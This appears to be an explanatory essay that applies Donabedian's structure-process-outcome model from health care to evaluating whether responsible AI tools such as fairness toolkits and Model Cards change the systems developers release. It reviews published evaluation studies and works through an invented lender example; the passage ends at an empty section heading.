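# Using Donabedian's structure-process-outcome model to evaluate whether responsible AI tools change what developers build

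## Donabedian's model and responsible AI tools

Responsible AI tools help people who make or oversee AI systems to find, assess or reduce ethical problems in them, such as a model that makes more errors for one group of people than for another. They include software, templates, checklists, workshop guides and audit procedures. Avedis Donabedian, a physician who studied health services, set out the structure-process-outcome model in 1966 to judge medical care from three kinds of evidence: the conditions under which doctors work (structure), what they do for patients (process), and what happens to the patients afterwards (outcome). Evaluators could use the same kinds of evidence to find out whether a responsible AI tool changes what developers build. No published study appears to have done so, so this application is a proposal that combines two literatures.

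### The tools and the question

In *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) place these tools between ethical principles and mathematical definitions of fairness, both of which developers find hard to use directly. The principles are too abstract to apply in daily work, and the mathematical definitions require considerable expertise until someone builds them into a tool. The researchers searched in late 2022 and found 145 tools that met their definition of a responsible AI tool.

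Software toolkits are the largest group in the sample they examined closely. Fairlearn, for instance, helps reduce unfairness in models that sort cases into two classes, such as loan applicants who will and will not repay. Documentation templates are also common. A Model Card is a standard form on which developers report where a model came from and how well it performs, and similar forms exist for datasets. Workshop guides provide an agenda for a meeting. In Consequence Scanning, a product team considers how releasing the product could affect society. Audit procedures use a reviewer from outside the company or from inside it, as in the framework for internal algorithmic auditing that Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues published in 2020. Checklists are simpler than any of these; one item might be that the team has tested the model on every group of people it will serve.

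A team can use any of these tools without changing its product. For example, it can complete every field of a Model Card and then release the model it would have released anyway. Evaluators therefore need to find out whether using a tool changes the system that the organisation releases. Berman and colleagues found that most published evaluations instead address how easily people can use the tool. They advise the field to learn from education and medicine, where researchers have long evaluated interventions in schools and hospitals that differ from one another and keep changing. They acknowledge that both are imperfect analogues.

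### Three kinds of evidence about medical care

Donabedian's *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (1966, reprinted in 2005) reviews evaluation methods. It covers interactions between physicians and patients, but not costs or the delivery of care to whole communities. Donabedian starts with the lack of an agreed definition of quality. In one study he cites, 24 administrative officials produced 80 criteria for judging patient care. He concedes that a definition of quality can be almost anything, although it ordinarily reflects the values of the medical system and the society around it. Anyone evaluating a fairness toolkit faces the same problem, because fairness also has competing definitions and the choice among them determines much of the rest of the evaluation.

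Donabedian discusses outcomes first. An outcome of medical care is its effect on the patient, such as recovery, restored function or survival. Earlier evaluators had measured death rates around birth and after surgery, and whether psychiatric patients returned to ordinary social life. Outcomes are appealing measures because few people dispute that survival is good, and many outcomes are concrete enough to count.

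Donabedian also lists many limits of outcomes, and these problems are not peculiar to AI. Factors other than care affect outcomes, so the evaluator must hold them constant. Some outcomes take decades to appear, by which time the appraisal comes too late and the patients are harder to compare. Medicine does not always work, and often nobody knows what rate of success to expect, so he calls for controlled comparisons. An evaluator can also pick the wrong outcome, such as survival for a condition that cripples but does not kill. Even what counts as a good result can depend on the patient. Doctors considered it good medicine to fix a dislocated hip in a set position, but this could cripple a Navajo patient who spent much of the day seated on the floor or in the saddle. An evaluator also cannot tell from bad aggregate outcomes what went wrong or where. Some of these problems are worse in AI because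 developers seldom meet the people their systems affect. Donabedian concludes that evaluators should use outcomes with discernment, but that outcomes remain "the ultimate validators of the effectiveness and quality of medical care".

Process is what doctors do: how they take a history, which tests they order, whether the evidence justifies the diagnosis and treatment, and how skilfully they operate. Evaluating process means asking whether doctors applied what the profession already knows to be good care, not how much medicine can achieve. This requires standards. Donabedian separates empirical standards, which come from actual practice elsewhere, from normative ones, which come from textbooks or expert panels. A hospital can meet an empirical standard and still fall well short of current knowledge, while a normative standard is only as good as the professional agreement behind it. A standard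 is also uninformative if everyone meets it. In a study of Canadian general practice, measuring blood pressure did not distinguish better physicians from worse ones because all of them did it well, and a checklist item that every team ticks would not distinguish between teams either. Donabedian considers judgments of process "less stable and less final" than those from outcomes, but they may be more relevant when the question is whether doctors practise medicine properly.

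Most of the evidence on process comes from clinical records, and Donabedian examines how far they can be trusted. One hospital's pathologist had reported uterine hyperplasia, an overgrowth of the lining of the womb, in 60 to 65 per cent of the relevant operations. An audit by the researcher P. A. Lembcke put the true figure between 5 and 8 per cent. A low rating may also reflect poor record-keeping rather than poor care. L. S. Rosenfeld separated the reasons for low ratings that poor record-keeping could explain from those it could not, and found that hospitals that did badly on one kind tended to do badly on the other. Interviewing the doctors was of limited help. M. A. Morehead, an experienced surveyor, described the discomfort of having either to accept their assurances that care had been optimal or to conclude that the assurances were untrue. Watching doctors at work avoids relying on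 records but may change how they behave.

Donabedian treats record-keeping both as part of good practice and as the source of information about the rest of practice. Documentation templates in AI development have the same two roles. A well-kept Model Card is good practice in itself, but it is weaker evidence that anyone did the tests properly.

Structure covers the setting and resources for care, including buildings, equipment, staff qualifications, administration and finance. Information about it is accessible and fairly concrete. Using it to judge quality assumes that good conditions lead to good care, and Donabedian found patchy support for that assumption. Two studies of general practice linked better care to better office facilities, laboratory equipment and an appointment system, but found no link to the physician's income, membership of professional associations or having an X-ray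 machine. In New York City, hospitals earned accreditation mainly by meeting a wide range of organisational standards, but accreditation did not appear to be independently related to the quality of care. A company that points to its ethics board and its installed copy of a fairness toolkit is offering structural evidence.

Donabedian's terms need only slight changes to fit AI development. Structure is the conditions of development: staff, time, authority, incentives, rules and the availability of the responsible AI tool. Process is what developers, or the AI agents they direct, do while making a system. The built system, meaning the dataset, model or product as released, comes between process and outcome. An outcome is a change in people's lives that an evaluator can attribute to the built system.

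If a lender adopts a fairness toolkit for its credit model, the installed toolkit is part of structure, and so is an employee's authority to delay a release. Process is the developers' work of measuring the model's errors separately for each group of applicants (a disaggregated evaluation) and retraining the model when the errors differ between groups. The built system has changed if the released model rejects fewer applicants from the disadvantaged group who would have repaid. An outcome would be that those applicants get loans they would otherwise have gone without and are better off as a result.

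### A chain of means and ends

Donabedian preferred to speak of an unbroken chain in which each result is the means to the next, because he thought a clean division of structure, process and outcome into means and ends was too simple. Even health may be a means to something further. In his hypothetical example, researchers want to know whether doctors should be authoritarian or permissive with their patients. They could judge each manner by how well patients comply with the doctor's recommendations, but compliance has value only if it improves health, so they would also need evidence that it does.

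Donabedian called intermediate results "procedural end points" and classified them as process, because they raise the same problems of standards and validation as other process measures. The system that developers build is one such result. It deserves a separate name because it is what a responsible AI tool should change, and an evaluator can inspect it without watching the developers work or tracing the people affected.

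In Donabedian's chain, each event is an end to the one before it and a necessary condition of the one after, so somebody has to validate the relation between every adjacent pair. He admits that this is laborious and that researchers more commonly ignore the links in the middle. Their causal inferences then weaken "in proportion to the distance separating the two events on the chain". His examples include studies that go straight from structure to outcome, such as work on a rehabilitation programme for nursing home patients that found no relationship with their physical condition. A null result like that is hard to interpret because the staff may not have delivered the programme as planned, or they may have done so and the programme does not work. A positive result is also hard to interpret. If companies that adopt fairness toolkits release fairer models, the toolkits may be the reason, or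 the kind of company that adopts a toolkit may be more likely to release fairer models anyway.

Donabedian's warning concerns inference. The effect itself can also shrink along the way, as some invented figures make clear. Suppose that 80 of 100 teams with access to a toolkit run it, that half of those change their model because of what they find, and that half of the changes survive until release:

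100 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20

Of 100 teams, 80 run the toolkit and 20 release a different system. An evaluator who counted only the teams running the toolkit would report 80 per cent success, while one who looked only at the releases would report 20 per cent and not know at which stage the other 80 teams had dropped out.

*Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, a systematic review from October 2026, covers 10 studies of AI systems that advise clinicians. Case-finding improved in a trial with electrocardiograms, results for diagnosis and the process of care were mixed, and neither of the two trials that measured outcomes important to patients showed a benefit. The reviewers could not establish a consistent progression from accurate diagnosis to healthier patients or identify a common cause for the differences in results. Clinicians did not always fully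 adopt the systems, and the studies generally examined different interventions, populations and steps between diagnosis and patient health.

### What an evaluator must already know

In *The quality of care. How can it be assessed?* (*Journal of the American Medical Association*, 1988), Donabedian put more weight than he had earlier on what evaluators need to know before they start. He argued that the three-part approach is possible only because good structure makes good process more likely, and good process makes a good outcome more likely. Somebody must establish these links beforehand, because an assessment of quality is not designed to do so. The ability to assess technical care is therefore "bounded by the strengths and weaknesses of our clinical science". Well-run trials had made some of that science firm, while other parts were open to question. For the effects of structure, he had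 to rely on the sciences of organisation, which he thought were young and had produced few findings, and he considered structural measures an imprecise way to judge quality.

Donabedian argues that measuring outcomes directly does not avoid this problem. So many factors influence an outcome that, even after extensive adjustment for them, nobody can be sure how much of it to credit to the care. To find out, the evaluator has to examine the process, and so faces the same problem again. He considers neither process nor outcome inherently the more valid measure, because the validity of both depends on the science that connects them. As a general rule, he recommends measuring structure, process and outcome together. The strengths of one can make up for the weaknesses of another, and findings that do not make sense together are a reason to recheck the design and the data.

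The most serious difficulty in borrowing Donabedian's model is probably the lack of evidence linking process to outcome in responsible AI. A doctor who withholds a proven drug gives bad care because trials have shown that the drug works. No comparable evidence shows that teams which hold workshops or fill in templates go on to release less harmful systems, and Berman and colleagues note that the field has yet to define a clear set of measures for process or outcome. An evaluator who sees developers using a tool diligently cannot yet conclude that the tool improves their systems.

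Donabedian treats quality assessment mainly as an administrative way to check that performance stays within acceptable limits. He separates it from clinical research, in which investigators test under rigorous controls whether a treatment works. Studying whether a tool changes what developers build is the equivalent of clinical research. Donabedian's model can guide what to measure and how the measurements should connect, but proving that the tool caused a change requires controlled comparisons.

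Donabedian argues that care was good if it followed the practice that doctors could have expected, at the time, to give the best results, even if it ended in disaster. This principle applies rather well to AI. Developers may test a model as thoroughly as anyone knows how at the time and still release a harmful one. An evaluator should be ready to report both a high rating for process and a bad outcome, because the two do not contradict each other.

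### Later readings of the model

The model became standard in health care. In a note on Donabedian's 1980 book, *The Definition of Quality and Approaches to Its Assessment*, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality describes his approach as the paradigm for measuring quality in the field. On the fiftieth anniversary of the original paper, Berwick and Fox (2016) called it a masterpiece and counted 5,784 citations of it through 2015. Donald Berwick is a paediatrician who had run the federal agency for Medicare and Medicaid, and Daniel Fox is a former president of the foundation whose journal published the paper.

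Berwick and Fox write that interpreters often oversimplify the model. Their example is a 2015 report from the National Academy of Medicine that described it in purely technocratic terms, as a health system with inputs, processes and outcomes. Donabedian said late in life that systems are "enabling mechanisms only" and that their success depends on the ethics of individuals. Berwick and Fox also rate his attention to governance and management as highly as his work on measurement. An evaluator of AI tools could easily repeat the mistake by sorting whatever metrics are available under structure, process and outcome.

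They do see gaps in Donabedian's work. He took an interest in patients' preferences, but he did not go nearly as far as the shift of power towards patients that the quality movement now seeks. He could not have anticipated the information age. He also only glimpsed how far excellence depends on treating health care as a system, in which executives, boards and regulators create the conditions for continual redesign. For AI tools, the gap concerning patients looks the most important, because the people a credit model affects may have had no part in deciding what counts as an improvement to it. Berman and colleagues suggest that such people could help design and conduct the evaluations.

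*The AI-Driven Healthcare Value Framework* (Alsharif, 2026) applies Donabedian's model to medical care that clinicians deliver with AI. It adds digital infrastructure and staff readiness to structure, AI-supported decisions and explainability to process, and equity, sustainability and clinician well-being to outcome, and it places a layer of governance around all three. The framework is based on a review of 58 sources, and nobody has yet tried it in a real health service. It covers the value that AI adds for patients, providers and health systems, so the AI system counts as part of the care. In an evaluation of a responsible AI tool, the AI system is instead what the developers build, and the question is whether the tool changed it.

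However, one of Alsharif's criticisms applies to both uses, which is that the original model is static and linear, and poorly suited to systems with continuous feedback. *AI-Enhanced Qualitative Analysis in Healthcare*, a January 2026 study based on interviews with leaders of top-performing academic medical centres, likewise presents a cycle of interrelated parts, with 10 factors. Some of this criticism fits the simplified version better than the 1966 text, in which Donabedian describes the relations between structure and process as complex, ambiguous and poorly understood. But his chain does run in one direction, whereas in AI development outcomes often change structure and process. Complaints about a released model can lead developers to revisit their data, and an embarrassing failure can lead a company to give its ethics team the staff and authority it lacked. An evaluator who uses the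 chain therefore needs to record the date of every measurement, or they may mistake a change in structure that followed a bad release for its cause.

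## What published evaluations of these tools have measured

In a scoping study of 37 publications about 27 tools, Berman and colleagues found that most published evaluations address ease of use.

They built their list between October and December 2022 from earlier reviews and a keyword search of the ACM Digital Library, a large collection of computing research. They found 243 candidates and removed 98, leaving 145 tools. Of the 98 removed, 35 were mathematical methods that practitioners could not use directly, 35 were organisations, information services or concepts, and 17 were sets of high-level principles. Seven others were unavailable or required a commercial licence, and the creators of the remaining four did not present them as addressing responsible AI.

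The researchers then chose 27 tools that differed in type, in the stage of development they served and in who had made them. Companies had created 15 of them. Of the 27, ten were software toolkits, six were documentation templates or similar aids to transparency, and five were workshop guides. The researchers found no evidence that anyone used seven of the tools. Because they selected for variety, their counts describe only this sample. They also read only public documents in English, so they would have missed any evaluation that a company did not publish.

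### Usability, efficacy and effectiveness

Usability is how easily the intended users can use a tool. Efficacy is whether the tool produces the desired result under ideal or laboratory conditions, and effectiveness is whether it does so in a real setting. To test the usability of a lender's fairness toolkit, researchers would check whether the lender's developers can install it and read its charts. To test efficacy, they might give developers a practice dataset of loans and check whether those with the toolkit build a fairer model than those without. To test effectiveness, they would check whether the developers' use of the toolkit changed the credit model that the lender released.

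A laboratory test is better evidence of a tool's usability than of its effectiveness. Berman and colleagues point out that a laboratory can reproduce most of what matters for ease of use, such as a familiar computer and the kind of data that participants handle every day. The coworkers and managers who decide what happens after a developer finds a problem are harder to reproduce.

A tool can be easy to use and still leave the product unchanged. For example, a developer can dutifully complete a Model Card without changing what they build. Ease of use can even do harm, because people may trust a convenient tool too much. One publication in the sample compared an automated tool with an interactive one and warned that automation, although more efficient, might lead users to explore less and therefore understand less.

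Many of these tools are also supposed to disrupt the way developers normally work. A review that holds up a release until somebody explains a gap in error rates will irritate the team and may score badly on a satisfaction survey, but it could still change the product. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 teams receive an easy tool and another 100 receive a demanding one. Ninety teams use the easy tool, and a tenth of them release a different system as a result. Only 40 complete the demanding one, but half of those release a different system:

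Easy tool: 100 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 9

Demanding tool: 100 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 20

The demanding tool changes more than twice as many systems, but usability still matters. If the demanding tool were so awkward that only 15 teams completed it, it would change seven or eight systems, and the easy tool would be the better choice.

### What the 37 publications measured

Most of the evaluations were qualitative. Evaluators interviewed users, ran workshops and watched people try the tools. The table shows how many publications used each main method except semi-structured interviews, and which part of Donabedian's model the evidence best fits. A publication can count in more than one row.

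| Method | Publications | Place in Donabedian's model |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop | 9 | Structure: quality of the tool and what participants can do with it |
| Survey following another activity | 7 | Structure: users' opinions of the tool |
| Worked example | 7 | Structure: what the tool can produce |
| Illustrative case study | 4 | Structure, with some evidence of process |
| Think-aloud interview, in which users describe their thoughts as they work | 3 | Structure: quality of the tool and what users can do with it |
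| Standalone survey | 3 | Structure: users' opinions of the tool |
| Tool makers' accounts of using their own tool | 3 | Process, as the makers report it |
| Contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question users during a task | 2 | Structure: quality of the tool and what users can do with it |
| Focus group | 2 | Structure: users' opinions of the tool |
| Interview of unspecified type | 2 | Structure: users' opinions of the tool |

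The evaluators did not use any of these methods to measure a change in a released system or in people's lives. Worked examples can show a toolkit narrowing the gap in errors between two groups, but only on a demonstration model.

Usability belongs under structure, even though evaluators measure it by watching people do things, because they are learning how good the tool is. Donabedian counted equipment as part of structure, and a responsible AI tool is a piece of equipment. The clarity of its charts is a condition of development, much as a scanner's ease of use is a condition of care in a hospital, and it doesn't depend on whether any team uses the tool on a real project.

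Evidence of poor usability is probably more informative than evidence of good usability, because developers who misread a tool are unlikely to make good decisions with it, while those who read it correctly may or may not act on what they learn. In an evaluation of an interactive version of Model Cards, almost half the participants could not correctly explain what the model did from the tool alone.

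Success on a laboratory task shows that a developer can do the work, but not that they do it on the job. A doctor may diagnose a textbook case correctly in an examination and miss the same condition at the end of a crowded clinic. In Donabedian's model, success on a set task is evidence about staff skills, which are part of structure. Process begins when the developer uses the tool on a system that the organisation intends to release.

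Many of the evaluations that Berman and colleagues read described their tasks or participants as realistic or "real world". The tasks often used the same few public datasets, including records of criminal defendants, German credit data and US census income data. Some evaluators recruited only within the large technology company that employed them, and others relied on computer science students. Participants usually worked alone, although teams build most AI systems. One study simulated a team by asking each participant to act as its decision-maker and providing an analysis supposedly by a colleague. It compared participants' willingness to deploy the model before and after a fairness analysis. This comes close to measuring process, but participants did not have to persuade a manager or risk missing a deadline.

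### The four publications that discuss effectiveness

Only four of the 37 publications discuss effectiveness directly. One reports a classroom trial of Value Cards, a set of teaching materials about the difficulties of designing fair systems. Another reports pilot workshops for the Model Card Authoring Toolkit, which helps community members compare models and choose those that fit their values. Both describe their results as evidence of "initial effectiveness".

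The third is about Judgment Call, a game in which product teams explore ethical problems through scenarios. Its creators argue that the game's effect on society comes from how well it supports this exploration. This assumes that a good discussion leads to a different product, and that the different product benefits the public. The fourth is about the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, which community groups use to challenge governments' use of AI. It notes that user-focused measures capture only part of what makes such a project succeed. As Berman and colleagues describe them, none of the four traces a tool's use to a change in a released system.

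This is understandable, because studying developers at work requires access that companies seldom give, and the people who evaluate a tool are often the small team that built it. Researchers also feel they must run a usability experiment to get published, even when it suits the system badly. Dan Olsen, writing about user-interface research in 2007, called this the usability trap. *Challenges of responsible AI in practice*, a scoping review, gives five reasons why responsible AI guidelines have failed to affect what organisations do, including the difficulty of putting measures of success into practice.

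The standard evaluators apply may be a more serious problem. Berman and colleagues found that designers commonly required a tool to fit into existing work, and evaluators then judged the tool against that requirement. The creators of one toolkit wanted people to use it "within their existing workflow having to write little or no code". This requirement is sensible if the aim is to get busy developers to adopt a tool, but it favours tools that leave established practice unchanged, even though the tools exist because established practice falls short.

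### A review of 226 tools

In a larger review, *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined whether tools' creators offered any evidence that their tools worked. They searched the research indexes Google Scholar and Scopus and took the first 100 papers for each combination of search terms. After removing duplicates, they had 1,313 papers, to which they added the tools from five earlier reviews. They discarded work on unrelated uses of AI, such as financial auditing, then excluded abstract principles and very narrow techniques, which left 226 tools.

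The researchers labelled each tool by the roles it served, from organisational leaders to affected communities, and by the stages of development it addressed. They also recorded whether its documentation mentioned any check of usability or effectiveness. It did for 82 tools, or 36.3 per cent. (The paper gives the number without such evidence as 151, but 226 minus 82 is 144, which matches its figure of 63.7 per cent.)

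The 36.3 per cent is best read as the share of tools that come with some evidence of any kind. The share with evidence of effectiveness must be smaller, because a test of the software's code or a hypothetical case study was enough to count as validation. Model Cards, for example, qualified with two hypothetical cases. The figure is too low in one respect, since it excludes studies that other researchers carried out after a tool's release. Kuehnert and colleagues defend this exclusion by arguing that a busy organisation is unlikely to look for evidence beyond the tool's own documentation.

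The tools also concentrate on certain roles and stages of AI development. Of the 82 validated tools, 78.0 per cent served developers and 53.7 per cent served designers, a group that includes product managers. Only 18.3 per cent served organisational leaders, 11.0 per cent served end users and 9.8 per cent served affected communities. Almost 60 per cent addressed statistical modelling, while 26.8 per cent addressed monitoring, 23.2 per cent addressed deployment and 17.1 per cent addressed the earliest stage, when an organisation decides whether an AI system is worth building. A tool could count under several roles and stages, so these figures do not add up to 100.

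The shortage of tools for leaders matters most for an evaluator using Donabedian's model, because leaders control much of what the model calls structure, including who can stop a release. A tool for developers may fail because nobody with that power has to respond to its results. There is also a serious gap at the earliest stage, when teams decide whether a system is worth building. Among the validated tools, Kuehnert and colleagues found only one that involved affected communities in that decision, Microsoft's Community Jury, and none that involved end users. Many of the tools for these two groups help only with monitoring, when the harm may already have happened.

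### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

More recent research suggests that companies now use these tools more, but it provides little new evidence about their effects. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published up to August 2025, of people who build AI in companies. Before 2022, studies consistently found that practitioners knew little about toolkits such as Fairlearn. Since 2023, researchers have found practitioners using them regularly and adapting them to their own work. Some companies now consider good documentation when they assess staff, which changes the incentives as well as the tools available.

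Most of this evidence is what practitioners told researchers. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys, 26 used workshops, and only two ran controlled experiments. Counting every toolkit user as a success would also include people who misuse the toolkit. One 2023 study in the review reported that many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what the metrics meant, then picked some of them to argue that their model was fair.

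Deng and colleagues note that researchers often evaluate tools from universities without the constraints of real development, and they call for more field tests. Their review excludes evaluations without human participants and includes nothing published after August 2025, so it is more useful as evidence of how researchers study practice than as a count of tool evaluations. Most of the studies concern predictive models, such as those that score loan applicants, so it is unclear how far the findings apply to companies building generative AI.

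Some newer evaluations have stronger designs. *AI LEGO* (2025) tested a tool that helps people in different jobs spot potential harms early in a project. In each team, an AI developer drafted a development plan, then a product manager and a user-experience designer separately reviewed it for harms. Every participant used Google Docs and two versions of the tool, and the researchers varied the order between teams so that practice would not favour one of them. This design improves on asking a lone user for an opinion because it includes several roles and a comparison. The researchers describe it as a test of effectiveness, but by the definitions above it tested efficacy, because the plans came from scenarios adapted from past AI incidents and the teams were not building products.

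Asking more developers the same questions does not solve the problem. *What Should I Do?* (2026) covers a neighbouring subject and presents guidelines for how software developers should use AI in their own work, based on the experience of 860 developers at Microsoft. A year later, the researchers asked 258 developers at Microsoft, GitHub and the drug company Pfizer to rate how clear and relevant each guideline was and whether they wanted to adopt it, and to describe how they would put the guidelines into practice. Few evaluations of responsible AI tools have had as many participants. But their answers are evidence about the quality of the guidelines and the intention to follow them, and do not show whether the developers went on to build anything differently.

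## Setting out how the tool is supposed to work and sorting the measures

Before measuring whether a tool changes what developers build, an evaluator has to write down what the tool should change and by what steps. Berman and colleagues recommend writing this as a series of if-then statements, which they call a theory of change, and ideally testing each one. When one cannot be tested, they advise evaluators to state the assumption openly so that other organisations can judge whether it holds for them.

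### Writing the causal chain

Their example is a standard form for documenting datasets. The evaluator has to settle the goal first. The form could improve how people put datasets together, or it could prevent others from misusing the datasets later, and these goals need different measures. Berman and colleagues take the goal of preventing misuse and set out a chain like this:

- If the people who document datasets record the relevant characteristics on the form,
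- and if practitioners read the form before choosing a dataset,
- then practitioners will train models only on datasets that suit the task.

Each statement can be tested with its own measure. An expert could compare a sample of completed forms with the datasets they describe. Access logs could show whether practitioners opened a form before choosing a dataset. To test the conclusion, a reviewer could count the models that teams trained on unsuitable data before and after the form came into use.

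The statements also help the evaluator find confounders. Berman and colleagues name the expertise and life experience of the people filling in the forms, and other considerations practitioners weigh, such as whether an alternative dataset exists. Someone with more expertise will probably fill in the form better and put together a better dataset, so good forms would accompany good datasets even if nobody read the forms. A practitioner with several datasets to choose from has more reason to read the documentation and can more easily avoid an unsuitable dataset.

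However, the chain leaves out a necessary step, which is that practitioners must reject datasets they know to be unsuitable. A practitioner may read that a dataset does not suit the task and still use it because the deadline is close and there is nothing better. This condition is easy to omit because it seems obvious, but it depends on deadlines and managers rather than on the form, and it may well be the one most likely to fail. To find such gaps, an evaluator can check whether a team could satisfy the "if" in each statement without producing the "then".

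### A chain for a lender's fairness toolkit

This section uses the example of an invented lender with 40 product teams. Each team maintains one credit model and releases a new version five times a year, so the lender makes 200 releases a year and has 40 models in use at any time. It has just introduced a fairness toolkit that runs disaggregated evaluations and offers ways to reduce any gaps between groups.

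The toolkit's goal is to reduce wrongful rejections, meaning rejections of people who would have repaid, among applicants from a disadvantaged group. The lender has set a limit on how far that group's rate of wrongful rejection may exceed the rate for other applicants. The chain could run as follows:

1. If the lender provides the toolkit, the time to use it and a person with authority to delay a release, then teams will run a disaggregated evaluation before they release a model.
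2. If the evaluation shows a gap above the limit, then the team will change the model.
3. If the team changes the model, then the released version will have a smaller gap.
4. If the released version has a smaller gap, then more applicants from the disadvantaged group who can repay will get loans, and the loans will leave them better off.

The third statement is less trivial than it looks, because a correction that works on last year's applications may fail on this year's, and a colleague may reverse it to recover some accuracy. The fourth combines two claims that are better tested separately, since a person can get a loan and be worse off for it.

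### Who counts as the patient

The chain does not settle which of these changes is the outcome. That depends on who corresponds to the patient in Donabedian's model.

If the developer corresponds to the clinician, the people affected by the system, such as loan applicants, are the patients, and the system is their treatment. The outcome is then what happens to those people. If the developer corresponds to the patient, the toolkit is the treatment, and the outcome is a change in how the developer works.

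Donabedian's definition of an outcome gives some support to the version of the model that treats the developer as the patient. *Whatever can go wrong, need not go wrong* (Alba and Straetemans, 2021), which adapts his model to epidemiological research, lists changes in knowledge and behaviour among his outcomes, alongside changes in health. In this sense, a diabetic patient who learns to monitor their blood sugar has had a good outcome, and by analogy so has a developer who learns to look for gaps in error rates.

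Whether the developer is treated as the patient or the clinician affects what an evaluator can claim. Suppose that 10 of the lender's 40 teams ran disaggregated evaluations before the toolkit arrived and 30 do a year later, but the gaps in the released models have not narrowed. If the developer is the patient, the evaluator can report an improved outcome in 20 teams. The same evidence shows only an improved process if the developer is the clinician, because the improvement has not reached the released models, let alone the applicants.

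Treating developers as patients is reasonable when a programme aims to change them, as a training course does. It also suits research on how these tools affect their users. In *Why do we do this?*, a paper on moral stress in AI ethics work, Rattay, Vakkuri and colleagues (2025) point out that little is known about how toolkits, checklists and workshops affect practitioners. A tool that alerts developers to problems they have no authority to fix could plausibly add to that stress. But an evaluator who uses this version cannot claim that the lender's models are fairer or that any applicant has benefited.

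A third candidate for the outcome is the built system. Alba and Straetemans count clean data, tables and graphs as the outcomes of an epidemiological study, and by the same reasoning a released model would be the outcome of AI development. Berman and colleagues leave open whether outcome measures for these tools should concern the AI system or the harm it does to people.

A safer approach is to treat the developer as the clinician and the built system as an intermediate result in its own category. Organisations adopt responsible AI tools to benefit the people their systems affect, so changes in developers' habits matter mainly as a means to that end. If the released model counted as an outcome, an evaluator could stop before checking whether those people benefited, and a fairer model helps nobody if loan officers overrule it. Counting the model as part of process would hide cases where teams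 work differently but release the same thing. An evaluator who can get no further than the built system can still usefully claim that the toolkit narrowed the gap in released models.

### Measures for the lender

The table gives measures for each part of the lender's chain, with a confounder that could produce a misleading result.

| Part of the model | Measures | Possible confounder |
|---|---|---|
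| Structure | Share of the 40 teams with the toolkit installed and time set aside for it; share with a named person who can delay a release | Managers who already care about fairness may provide more time and also press for fairer models |
| Process | Share of the 200 releases that follow a disaggregated evaluation; share of gaps above the limit that lead the team to change the model | More skilled developers may use the toolkit more and also build fairer models without it |
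| Built system | Gap in wrongful rejections between groups, for each released model | Better data on applicants may make it easier to run the toolkit and also make the model more accurate |
| Outcome | Number of people in the disadvantaged group who get and repay loans that the earlier model would have denied them; borrowers' total debts two years later | A regulator's inquiry may prompt teams to use the toolkit and loan officers to approve more applications |

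The evaluator needs both process measures. If the teams use AI agents to write and test code, an agent may run the toolkit automatically before every release, and the first measure would then reach 100 per cent without any developer reading the results. The second measure shows whether the results made a difference. Two hundred releases from 40 teams also provide less evidence than 200 unrelated releases would, because a team's successive models resemble one another.

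Some measures are hard to classify. For example, the toolkit may produce a fairness report that the team publishes with its model, and the report could be mistaken for part of the system. One test is whether a change in the measure could alter how the system treats any applicant. Making the report longer or clearer would not, so the report is evidence of process.

### Two similar schemes

*Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) sorts measures of accountability into process, resource and product metrics. The metrics come from 40 academic studies and 24 other documents, such as government frameworks. The categories resemble Donabedian's, but many of the measures do not belong in the matching part of his model.

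The catalogue has 11 process metrics, most of which are yes-or-no questions. Five cover whether an organisation has defined responsibilities, a governance committee, a stated tolerance for risk, training, and a way to assess its staff's competence. All five would be structure in Donabedian's model. Another four concern auditing and keeping records of the data, the model and the wider system, which fit his idea of process. The last two are incident reporting and redundancy, which is a feature of the built system (backup components take over when something fails).

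The resource metrics cover laws, guidelines and documentation tools, so they belong to structure. The product metrics are the most likely to mislead. Most refer to documents that an organisation produces along the way, such as training certificates, policies and audit reports. A few refer to features of the system, such as automatic logging or a way for users to report problems, but none of the product metrics measures an effect on people.

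The lender could therefore satisfy all 11 process metrics and hold every certificate without releasing a different model. The catalogue is meant for accountability, to help organisations show who is responsible for what and provide the evidence, so this is not a serious fault. Xia and colleagues also describe the yes-or-no format as a first step. Evaluators can take measures of structure and process from the catalogue, but they will have to find most of their measures of the built system, and all of their measures of outcome, elsewhere.

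The Office of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) uses a scheme much closer to Donabedian's. It monitors governments' commitments with structural indicators, their efforts with process indicators, and the results with outcome indicators. The *Report on Indicators for Promoting and Monitoring the Implementation of Human Rights* (2008) gives a practical reason for this choice: people who work in development policy already knew these categories.

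A later guide, the United Nations' *Human Rights Indicators* (2012), requires each process indicator to connect a structural indicator to an outcome indicator, preferably through a conceptual or empirical relationship. For the right to health, the structural indicator might be the time frame and coverage of a national policy on child nutrition. The process indicator would be the proportion of schoolchildren who receive health and nutrition education, and the outcome indicator would be the proportion of children under five who are underweight. An evaluator applying this rule to the lender would drop any process measure that did not connect the lender's arrangements to its models, probably starting with the number of developers who attended the toolkit's launch event.

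The guide also recommends measuring what a process physically achieves rather than the money spent on it, because regions that spend less per person sometimes get better results. The lender's evaluator should likewise count evaluations and corrected models rather than the toolkit's budget.

The guide also distinguishes flows from stocks. A flow is what happens over a period, such as the number of people a state arbitrarily detains in a year, while a stock is what exists at one moment, such as the number in detention on 31 December. For the lender, the 200 releases are a flow and the 40 models in use are a stock. Both are worth measuring, because if 36 teams fix their models but the other four teams' models handle most of the applications, the average release will look much better than the average applicant's experience.

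The UN scheme draws the line between structure and process differently from Donabedian's model. Its structural indicators cover laws, policies and institutions, and it counts budget allocations as process, whereas Donabedian would count them as structure. This difference is a reason to measure promises and resources separately, because the lender can publish a fairness policy without giving any team time to carry it out.

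The guide also shows that an indicator's category depends on the goal. The proportion of people with health insurance is a process indicator for the right to health but an outcome indicator for the right to social security. A developer's behaviour can likewise be a process measure for one goal and an outcome measure for another, so an evaluator should state the tool's goal before sorting the measures.

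### Whether the tool's own goals are too narrow

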